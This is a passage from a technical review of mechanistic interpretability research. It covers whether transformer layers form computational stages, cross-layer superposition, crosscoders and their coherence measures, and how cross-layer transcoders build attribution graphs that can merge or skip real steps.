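The early layers are the strongest candidates for a stage. They join the pieces of a word, a distinct task that nearly every text requires, and later layers clearly depend on the result. But the damage from moving the first layer shows only that the other layers depend on its output, not which part of that output they use or how many of the next few layers belong to the same stage.

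The final layers also have a recognisable function, which is to adjust the probabilities of particular tokens. Their order matters in Pythia, but Lad and colleagues suspect this is because they change the residual stream so much. A large update can make a swap harmful even if neither layer performs a separate step. GPT-2 tolerates the same swap, which is further reason not to treat the order as universal.

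It is harder to defend the claim that feature engineering and prediction are successive stages. The MLPs' behaviour does seem to change near the middle, and a model presumably needs some features before it can predict from them. But swapping neighbours gives little evidence about whether one large group has to come before another, because each swap moves a layer by only one place. Reversing the middle of Llama2-7B is a more severe test, and performance on most tasks fell gradually, which is evidence against a strict boundary there. A cleaner test would move the whole second group after the third while keeping the order of layers within each group.

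For now, I think the four groups are best understood as statistical tendencies with gradual boundaries, though the first few layers are a partial exception. The three-stage version is an even weaker account of the steps in a computation, because its middle stage depends so much on the design of attention.

The groups are also too broad to show how a model answers a question like the one about Dallas. Finding Texas and finding its capital both require recalling a fact, so on the four-stage account both could happen during feature engineering. A model could follow all four stages on average and still reach "Austin" in two steps or by recalling it directly.

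## Features built by several layers together

To tell these two routes apart, researchers have to follow particular features, such as the one for Texas, through the model. This is harder when neurons in several layers produce a feature jointly than when a single layer produces it. The October 2024 crosscoder report by Lindsey and colleagues calls this joint production cross-layer superposition.

### How two layers can share one step

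In ordinary superposition, several neurons in one layer represent a feature together, and each neuron helps represent several features. Because neighbouring layers read almost the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, the neurons that represent a feature can also be in different layers and work in parallel.

Suppose a neuron in layer 10 responds to Dallas and to jazz, and a neuron in layer 11 responds to Dallas and to chess. Each adds 0.5 to the Texas entry v when it is active. A text about Dallas raises v to 1, while a text about only jazz or only chess raises it to 0.5. A neuron in layer 12 that computes ReLU(2v − 1) then outputs 1 for Dallas and 0 for the other two. It is wrong only on texts about both jazz and chess, which are rare. A researcher looking at the output of layer 10 alone couldn't tell Dallas from jazz, because the Texas feature exists only in the sum of the two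 neurons' contributions.

Lindsey and colleagues think that a model might naturally split its work this way if it has more layers than its circuits have steps, as GPT-3 seems to have for the Dallas question. Splitting the work would let the model use neurons from several layers to compute Texas, instead of only one layer's neurons. But a model doesn't have to split the work, and a spare layer could also do something unrelated.

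### Persisting, amplified and jointly computed features

A feature that only one layer produced can be present in many later layers, because the residual stream carries it forward. A later layer can also strengthen an existing feature. In neither case are the layers computing the feature together, though the second can look exactly as if they were.

In an example with four layers, the Dallas entry u is 1 and the Texas entry v starts at 0. If the feature only persists, layer 1 adds u to v and the other layers don't change v. If it is amplified, layer 1 adds u to v, and then layers 2, 3 and 4 read the current v and add v, v/2 and v/3 to it, respectively. If the layers compute it jointly, each of the four adds u to v.

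| Case | v after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Final v without layer 1 | Final v without layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persisting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplified | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Jointly computed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The amplified and jointly computed features have the same strength at every depth, so methods that only read the stream cannot distinguish them, but ablating layer 1 can. In the amplified case, layer 1 is a stage by itself because the other layers can add nothing without it, even though it supplies only a quarter of the final value. In the joint case, only the four layers as a group could be a stage.

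### One dictionary for all layers

When a feature persists across several layers, sparse autoencoders trained on one layer each have to learn it separately. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present through five layers, and a third feature, computed from those two, is present from the third of these layers onwards. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features, and most of the arrows connecting them would show only that a feature had persisted, whereas a single dictionary for all five layers could list just three features.

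A crosscoder is such a dictionary. Write a_l for the activations at layer l and one token position. The encoder adds up readings from all the layers:

f = ReLU(E_1 a_1 + E_2 a_2 + … + E_L a_L + b)

Each E_l is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The entry f_i is the strength of feature i, and there is one such number for the whole stack. The decoder then reconstructs each layer separately:

â_l = D_l f + c_l

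Column i of D_l, written d_(i,l), is the direction of feature i at layer l, so a feature can have a different direction and length at each layer. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖a_l − â_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_(i,1)‖ + ‖d_(i,2)‖ + … + ‖d_(i,L)‖)

This loss extends a sparse autoencoder's loss to all layers, but it penalizes each active feature by its strength times the total length of its decoder directions. Without the lengths, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every strength f_i and lengthening the directions to match.

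The crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's directions across layers. An alternative is to join the directions into one long vector and use its length. A feature with length 1 at each of 18 layers would then have a penalty of √18 ≈ 4.2, while 18 separate autoencoders would have a total penalty of 18 for the same directions. The crosscoder would get a lower penalty just for spreading features over layers. Summing the lengths removes this advantage, so researchers can compare the loss fairly with that of separate autoencoders, and features that belong to one layer can still appear. Lindsey and colleagues say the long-vector version may be better when neither of these things matters.

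The choice of penalty also affects which features researchers find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study that trained crosscoders on two models at once instead of on several layers. Penalizing the sum of the lengths encouraged features that belonged to only one model, while penalizing the joint length produced no such features. Across layers, the same choice could make features look more local or more widespread than they are.

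### Which layers a feature can read

The crosscoder above is *acausal* because every feature reads from all layers and writes to all layers. The strength of a feature at layer 3 can therefore depend on activations at layer 15, which the model computes later. This dependence is acceptable for listing features but not for tracing how one produces another.

In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In a *strictly causal* crosscoder, each feature predicts only what the model computes after the point where the feature reads. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs from the residual stream, are strictly causal. They can't capture what attention computes, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest options such as holding the attention pattern fixed for each prompt.

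In one comparison, a weakly causal crosscoder, which reads each feature from a single layer, made slightly better use of training compute than an acausal one, which reads from all the layers. But it needed three to four times as many features to perform as well. If one layer produced each feature in full and later layers only preserved it, reading from that layer should be enough, so the need for extra features may mean that later layers add something. However, an encoder that reads all the layers can also average out interference between features, which would help even with a feature that only persists.

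### The 18-layer experiment

For their main comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer in an 18-layer model, and a separate autoencoder for each layer. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But a crosscoder feature has weights at all 18 layers and takes 18 times as much compute to train as a feature of a single autoencoder. At large amounts of compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

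The crosscoder did far better than the separate autoencoders when the researchers measured reconstruction error against the number of features active across the whole model. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a feature that persists through the layers counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the autoencoders. The result is good evidence that the layers hold a lot of overlapping information, but features persisting from layer to layer would be enough to produce that overlap.

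The researchers then looked at the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features. Most peaked in one layer and weakened in the layers before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but often the change was gradual, and many features had considerable length in most or all layers.

In another experiment, the researchers restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to the whole stack, so there was no sign that features typically span a particular number of layers. If most features had spanned four layers, for example, widening the window beyond four should have helped much less.

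We would expect the gradual profiles if several layers built a feature together. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that a feature could also be "unambiguously produced at one layer and then amplified at the next layer". They say more research, ideally tracing the circuits, is needed to tell which explanation is right.

A smaller experiment compared three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each. The researchers sorted the features into four groups according to the layers where their decoder vectors were long. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This resembles the division into early, middle and late layers that other work found by deleting layers, but the researchers chose the number of groups themselves and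 call their analysis very preliminary.

### Directions that drift

Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions were much more alike from layer to layer than chance would produce, but still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. If the residual stream were only carrying these features upwards, their directions would stay the same. Yun and colleagues had earlier counted a feature as the same across layers only if it kept its direction, while a crosscoder counts it as the same if it is active on the same data.

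One source of drift seems to be the MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, but let the encoder read only the stream. The features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the output and those in both. For features in both, the direction in the stream and the direction in the output were only weakly correlated on average. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features without non-linear change but write them in a different direction.

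A layer can therefore contribute to a feature by re-encoding it rather than by amplifying or computing it. The features found only in the output are more likely to have been newly computed. One of these was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were features for particular words of this kind in particular contexts. The researchers had the impression that new features were often more abstract than their inputs, as this one was, but they don't report a measurement of this.

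Apparent drift could also be a step in the computation. Suppose that a Dallas feature in layer 5 and a Texas feature in layer 12 were almost always active at the same positions. The crosscoder could represent both as one feature whose direction changed between the two layers, and the lookup of Texas from Dallas would then look like drift. Texts about Houston should prevent this, because they activate the Texas feature without the Dallas feature. For a state known mainly through one city, the training data might contain too few texts about its other cities.

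### Which layers determine a feature's strength

The decoder lengths show how much a feature helps to reconstruct each layer, but not which layers its strength depends on, because the encoder sets the strength. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

For the decoder, let N_l be the length of a feature's direction at layer l. Their *norm coherence* is

(N_1 + N_2 + … + N_L) / max N_l

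For the encoder, they set the activations of layer l to zero at the crosscoder's input and left the other layers alone. Let S_l be the average relative change in the feature's strength. The *functional coherence* is

(S_1 + S_2 + … + S_L) / max S_l

Both measures range from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to L, when all layers contribute equally. For example, a feature with decoder length 1 at each of eight layers has a norm coherence of 8. If hiding one layer lowers the feature's strength by 90%, hiding another lowers it by 30%, and hiding any of the rest changes nothing, its functional coherence is only 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.3.

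Demou and colleagues studied eight neighbouring middle layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia 410M, for which they show the full distributions, the standard crosscoder's features averaged above 7 in norm coherence but about 2 in functional coherence. So one or two layers determined how active a typical feature was, even though its decoder wrote about equally to all eight.

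They give two reasons. Nothing in a standard crosscoder ties a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and nothing discourages a feature from relying on a single layer. Their factorised masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, changes both. It builds the encoder weights from three smaller sets of matrices, so the weight for dimension j of the stream, feature i and layer l is

E[j, i, l] = trace(P_j Q_i R_l)

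where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. Since all layers share the P and Q matrices, an adjustment that improves a feature at one layer also changes it at the others.

During training, the fmxcoder also hides each layer's activations with 5% probability, independently for every token, but still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is hidden for about a third of tokens, since 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34. A feature that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that can draw on several layers.

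Masking and factorisation together roughly doubled the average functional coherence, while factorisation alone left it about the same. The researchers also tested how well a single feature could classify texts, for instance by topic, language or sentiment. The table gives the average F1 score over six such tasks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 100.

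| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoders also had roughly 25–50% lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder, though in Gemma their error was still higher than that of separate autoencoders. Using GPT-4o mini as a judge, Demou and colleagues classed 3,319 of the fmxcoder's 16,384 Gemma features as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. They acknowledge that the judge isn't always reliable. One feature with high functional coherence was for US states and cities, while those with low coherence included detectors for digits and closing brackets.

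Spreading features over more layers doesn't explain all of these large gains. The version without masking classified best, even though its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Adding masking lowered the classification scores by about 5 to 9 points. Sharing weights between layers seems to produce more useful features, whether or not those features depend on many layers.

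### What the coherence results change

These results make decoder lengths much weaker evidence that several layers determine a feature's strength. The gradual profiles from the 18-layer model could belong to features that the crosscoder reads mostly at one or two depths. The comparison of three models is also affected, because it sorted features by the same lengths.

But Demou and colleagues tested a different crosscoder from the original. Theirs keeps only the strongest features, about 64 per token, has no penalty on decoder lengths, and covers eight neighbouring layers rather than a whole stack. Their main results come from one training run for each model and method. The decoder profiles also differ, since most features in the 18-layer model peaked at a particular layer. We don't know how functionally coherent those features would have been.

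Low functional coherence also doesn't mean that one or two layers built the feature. If layer 9 writes a Texas feature and the stream carries it unchanged to layer 16, an encoder can read it at any one of those eight layers and ignore the rest. The same is true if layers 1 to 8 built the feature together, because by layer 9 the stream contains their sum. High coherence doesn't show that several layers built a feature, either. The states-and-cities feature scored 6.9 out of 8, but masking had trained the encoder to read several layers, which it could have done even if the feature merely persisted across them.

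Both measures leave the language model unchanged. Hiding a layer from the crosscoder shows what the crosscoder uses. To find out which layers build a feature, researchers could train a crosscoder on what each MLP adds to the stream and then ablate those additions one at a time. If the contributions from layers 11 to 14 hardly changed when layer 10's contribution was removed, the layers would be working in parallel. If they disappeared, the later layers' contributions would depend on layer 10's. Demou and colleagues haven't yet tried fmxcoders on MLP outputs.

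### What theory can't yet say

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, gave an early argument, based on the shape of models, that features might extend over several layers. It starts from the finding that a transformer's performance depends mostly on its number of parameters and hardly at all on whether it is wide or deep. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with 40 layers of width 1,000 has about as many parameters as one with 10 layers of width 2,000. But Katta counts neurons by adding up the widths of the layers, which gives 40,000 for the first model and 20,000 for the second.

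If both models learn the same features, the second has to fit twice as many into each neuron. How many features a layer can hold depends on how rarely they are active in the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the models learn different features or the theory of superposition within a layer is incomplete. Cross-layer superposition could account for this discrepancy only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons.

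Katta uses a formula for the most features that a layer could hold, but treats the result as the number it does hold. The deeper model might not use all of its capacity. Adding up the widths is also questionable in a transformer, because all the layers write to the same residual stream.

For one linear map to read back any combination of k active features from a single layer, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k². With more elaborate decoding, a width that grows roughly in proportion to k is enough. Shi and colleagues found no published bound of this kind for features that extend across layers.

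They explain that such a bound first has to specify which activations are available. A researcher with a crosscoder sees every layer at once, but a later layer has access only to the stream that reaches it. The layers' widths can't simply be added, because each state depends on earlier ones. In an extreme case, four layers of width 1,000 that add nothing to the stream would give a researcher the same 1,000 numbers four times.

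Even with a bound, researchers couldn't easily check how close a model comes to it, because they don't know how many features the model has. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that a dictionary of 13 million features included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops there. He took this to suggest that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary.

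Storing features is also different from computing new ones. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a hand-built network that performs more computations than it has neurons. The design corrects an earlier version, whose errors grew too much over several layers. This shows that such a network can exist, but Shi and colleagues know of no guarantee that ordinary training would produce one. Attention makes the problem harder. In preliminary work, Anthropic reports significant evidence of attention representations that cross layers, which a theory of MLPs alone wouldn't cover.

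Another approach is to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits the weights into components that add up to the original, only a few of which are needed for any one input. It recovered representations distributed across layers in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. A successor that needs less compute uses components that each lie within a single weight matrix, so researchers have to work out which components belong to the same mechanism. Its developers knew the right groups in their toy networks and left a method for finding them to future work.

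## Cross-layer transcoders and the graphs they produce

A crosscoder lists features that span several layers, but explaining an answer to a particular prompt also requires knowing which features produced which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at Anthropic. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a much larger set of sparse features and draws a graph of how the active ones affect each other. One feature can write to many layers, so the steps in the graph don't have to match the layers of the model.

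### Reading at one layer and writing to many

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder, or PLT, does this for one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, covers all the MLPs together. Write x_l for the residual stream just before the MLP in layer l. The CLT's encoder computes the strengths of that layer's features:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

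E_l is a matrix, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The CLT then predicts the MLP's output y_l as

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Each feature therefore reads from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. A PLT keeps only the last term of the sum. Training adjusts all the layers of the CLT together to minimise

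Σ_l ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_(i,l)‖ a_(i,l))

a_(i,l) is the strength of feature i in layer l, d_(i,l) is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants. Tanh rises roughly in proportion to its input at first and then levels off at 1, so strengthening an already very strong feature adds hardly any penalty.

The penalty joins a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses its length, so it favours features that write to many layers. The crosscoder's penalty has the same effect when it is computed this way.

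Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers and others wrote strongly all the way to the last layer, but most fell in between.

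### Replacing the MLPs

To test a CLT, the researchers replaced every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction and called the result the replacement model. Attention works as usual, but errors at one layer change the input to later layers, so they can build up. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. CLTs did better on this test than PLTs with the same total number of features.

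A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. It still uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, but it copies the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model's run on that prompt. At each layer and token position, it adds an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's prediction.

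The error terms make the local replacement model reproduce all the original activations and outputs exactly, however inaccurate the CLT is. If a CLT always predicted zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs and the match would still be exact. Researchers therefore have to check how much of the computation the features account for, and whether the replacement model responds to perturbations in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues call this second property *mechanistic faithfulness*.

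### From features to a graph

With attention patterns and normalisation scales held fixed, the only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The researchers can then calculate exactly how much each feature adds to the input of another. They draw these effects as an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

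edge(s→t) = a_s Σ_l d_(s→l)ᵀ J_(l→t) e_t

The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer just before the one where t reads. The vector d_(s→l) is what s writes to layer l per unit of strength, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J_(l→t) carries a vector from layer l to where t reads it, through the residual stream and any attention heads on the way. The sum of all the edges into t is the input to its threshold function.

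Suppose a Copenhagen feature in layer 1 has strength 2 and feeds a Denmark feature in layer 4. If the Copenhagen feature's decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the direction that the Denmark feature reads, the edge between the two features is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. The graph shows only this total, not how much of the Copenhagen signal came from each layer's MLP.

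Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If A is the matrix of these edges, then the total influence of each node on every other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one link, A² covers paths of two, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Taking absolute values means that a node which strongly suppresses the answer also counts as important.

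In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word lead to features for saying its first letter, such as "say D". These lead to "say DA" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". The researchers interpreted the features and grouped similar ones by hand, so the simple diagram of a few steps depends partly on their judgement.

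### Seven links of Copenhagen features

Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the expected answer is "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt, built with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

The chain is an example of amplification. A model may need to write the same information repeatedly because, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Normalisation rescales the whole stream, so information written in an early layer becomes weaker relative to later additions unless later layers strengthen it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their 18-layer model. PLTs represent each round of strengthening with a new feature, while a CLT can represent all of them with one.

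In the earlier four-layer amplification example, only layer 1 reads the Dallas entry u, and the later layers build on the Texas entry v. PLTs could represent this with four features, each depending on the ones before it. A CLT could instead use one feature that reads u in layer 1 and writes 1 to all four layers, reproducing every layer's output exactly.

The same CLT feature would be equally accurate if all four layers computed v directly from u. But if a researcher removes layer 1's contribution, v ends at 0 in the amplifying model and at 3 in the parallel model. Removing only what the CLT feature writes to layer 1 leaves v at 3 in both cases, so the CLT does not distinguish a layer that starts a chain from one of several layers that each compute part of v from u.

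Ameisen and colleagues see advantages in collapsing a chain of repeated features. Researchers don't have to find and group those features themselves. The graph is also less fragile, because if a PLT misses one feature in a chain, researchers may be unable to trace the path further back. They give an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs for a graph of a capital-city analogy, apparently this one. These figures accompany graphs of a single prompt, so they shouldn't be read as averages over many prompts. In a separate comparison over a set of pretraining texts, the researchers measured how much influence travelled along paths of each length. They count shorter paths among the CLT's most important advantages.

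They also acknowledge that the CLT has "a different causal structure than the underlying model". In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in turn, with each link leading to a later layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT reaches the right answer by a different mechanism and makes the Copenhagen representation seem complete at layer 1.

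But the PLT graph also comes from a substitute for the model, so it could be wrong about the chain. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, around half of the feature activations came from features that closely matched a single MLP neuron, but such features were much rarer in early layers. Features that didn't match a neuron varied more between training runs, and their response to small changes in the input didn't match the MLP's. Retraining the PLTs from another random seed would therefore be a useful check on the Copenhagen chain, and ablating the model's own MLP outputs one layer at a time would be a better one.

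### Why shorter graphs get higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph its features explain. For the *replacement score*, they trace influence back from the output until it reaches either the prompt's tokens or an error term, and take the share that reaches the tokens. *Completeness* measures the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms, so it gives partial credit when influence passes through features before reaching an error term.

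For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. Like the path lengths, these figures come from a single prompt, but the researchers also found that switching from PLTs to CLTs gave the biggest improvement in their averages over many prompts. The completeness of the two graphs was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

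Shorter paths could explain much of this difference. Suppose error terms supply 20% of the input to every node. The share of influence that reaches the tokens is then 0.8² = 0.64 if every path has two links, but only 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if every path has four. A CLT that merged a real chain into one feature would therefore raise the replacement score without describing the model any better.

Later work confirms the advantage but suggests it is smaller. In a joint replication across five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with roughly the same number of parameters on GPT-2. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, but PLTs were not dramatically worse. The researchers also fine-tuned one set of PLTs to match the model's output probabilities more closely. This reduced the measured difference in outputs from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the replacement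 score, from 0.723 to 0.705. A substitute can therefore get better at reproducing the model's outputs while its graph explains less. The researchers say it is still an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs replaced the MLPs of an image model about equally well. It continued with CLTs because only they show explicitly what a feature contributes to later layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so the method isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

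Even the choice of transcoders over neurons is less settled than it was in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues found that both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders clearly outperformed a version of the model that kept only its most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result for per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, until they trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The neurons then matched the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, though they still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a graph includes the right steps.

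### Testing the graph by changing the model

Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects are as predicted. If the feature writes to several layers, adding its decoder vectors at each one could count the same effect twice. For example, its vector for layer 3 may describe an effect that its output at layer 2 would have caused anyway. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed, so that only the layers after that range can respond.

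They point out that a direct link is almost certain to pass this test, because the experiment uses the same decoder and encoder vectors as the graph. A more informative test is to check the effects further along. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" or those for "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" features, as the graph predicted. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second was 0.72. However, the experiments on particular prompts support the broad outline of a mechanism better than its details, because they usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than switching them off, and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect.

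Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter version of this test on Qwen-3 models, with graphs built from PLTs. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an", apparently because "accountant" is likely to follow. In the graph, accountant features activate features for saying "a" or "an". Changing the accountant features affected the article much less when all other features were frozen than when they could respond. This is good evidence that the accountant features do influence the "a" or "an" features, and that the latter carry much of the effect.

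Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in it and in the original model, still with attention fixed, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that the component of one shift along the other accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the first shift's squared length.

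The errors grew substantially over later layers. The direction of the shift gradually became less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation scales fixed. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on direction, so training a larger CLT doesn't seem to solve the problem. The growth in errors is also a reason to trust short sections of a graph more than long chains, though long chains are the most relevant to whether a model works in stages.

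PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that. So these tests don't show that PLTs are more faithful overall, even though PLTs keep chains that a CLT merges. The tests average over many kinds of change, so a difference that matters only in amplification chains might not stand out.

### What depth means in an attribution graph

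In an attribution graph, a feature's depth is the number of links between it and a token of the prompt, rather than the number of layers, as in the model itself. A link from layer 1 to layer 17 counts the same as one from layer 5 to layer 6, so a feature in a late layer can be one link away from the prompt. Causes still come before effects in the graph, because links lead only to later layers, at the same or a later token position.

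Links are better candidates for the steps of a mechanism because each one represents one feature's contribution to another. Researchers can sometimes show that a link is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues do this for addition, where a feature for "the sum is 5" can't be computed directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold is applied, such a feature would add a value for the first number to a value for the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four values. If the feature is active for both pairs that sum to 5, it must also be active for at least one of the pairs that don't.

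For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These led to an intermediate step, features for sums ending in 5. A separate path estimated the rough size of the sum, and the two paths combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, most of the size path stayed intact and the model answered 98. The steps within each path happen in order, but neither path has to finish before the other, so the graph doesn't fit a single sequence of stages.

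The average path length doesn't measure how many steps the model takes. Suppose half of the influence on an answer travels along a direct link and the other half along a path with three links. The average is two, although no path has two links. Merging amplification chains also shortens the paths. A single link can pass through several attention heads, so information that one head copies and another copies again can count as taking one step.

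### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph includes the information that attention moves but doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" has little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph can't show.

Holding attention fixed hides the induction circuit, as it does in the path expansion of attention-only models. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph had direct links from "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but nothing in it showed that the model chose "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph therefore shows a mechanism that requires two layers in sequence as a single step.

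The graphs have the same problem with more complicated answers. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter before 1945, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three "correct answer" features and showed that they were crucial by changing them. The perturbation tests on whole models wouldn't have revealed this gap because, like the graph, they hold attention fixed.

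Researchers have since extended the graphs to cover attention. Kamath and colleagues trace how pairs of features make one position attend to another, and in 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, added a tool that includes attention. Suppression is harder to handle because the graphs normally show only active features, which leaves out steps that work by keeping a feature switched off. In Haiku, for example, features for a familiar name suppress "can't answer" features, and the researchers found this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

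## When a cross-layer transcoder skips a real step

The features that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged in the Copenhagen graph all stood for the same thing. Merging does more harm when a later layer turns one feature into a different one, because the graph then loses a step of the computation. To find out whether this happens, researchers need a model whose steps they already know, and they don't know the steps of any large language model. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) therefore set the weights of a tiny network by hand.

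### A network with two known steps

The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true for four of the 16 possible inputs. The network has a residual stream and two MLP layers but no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

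g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

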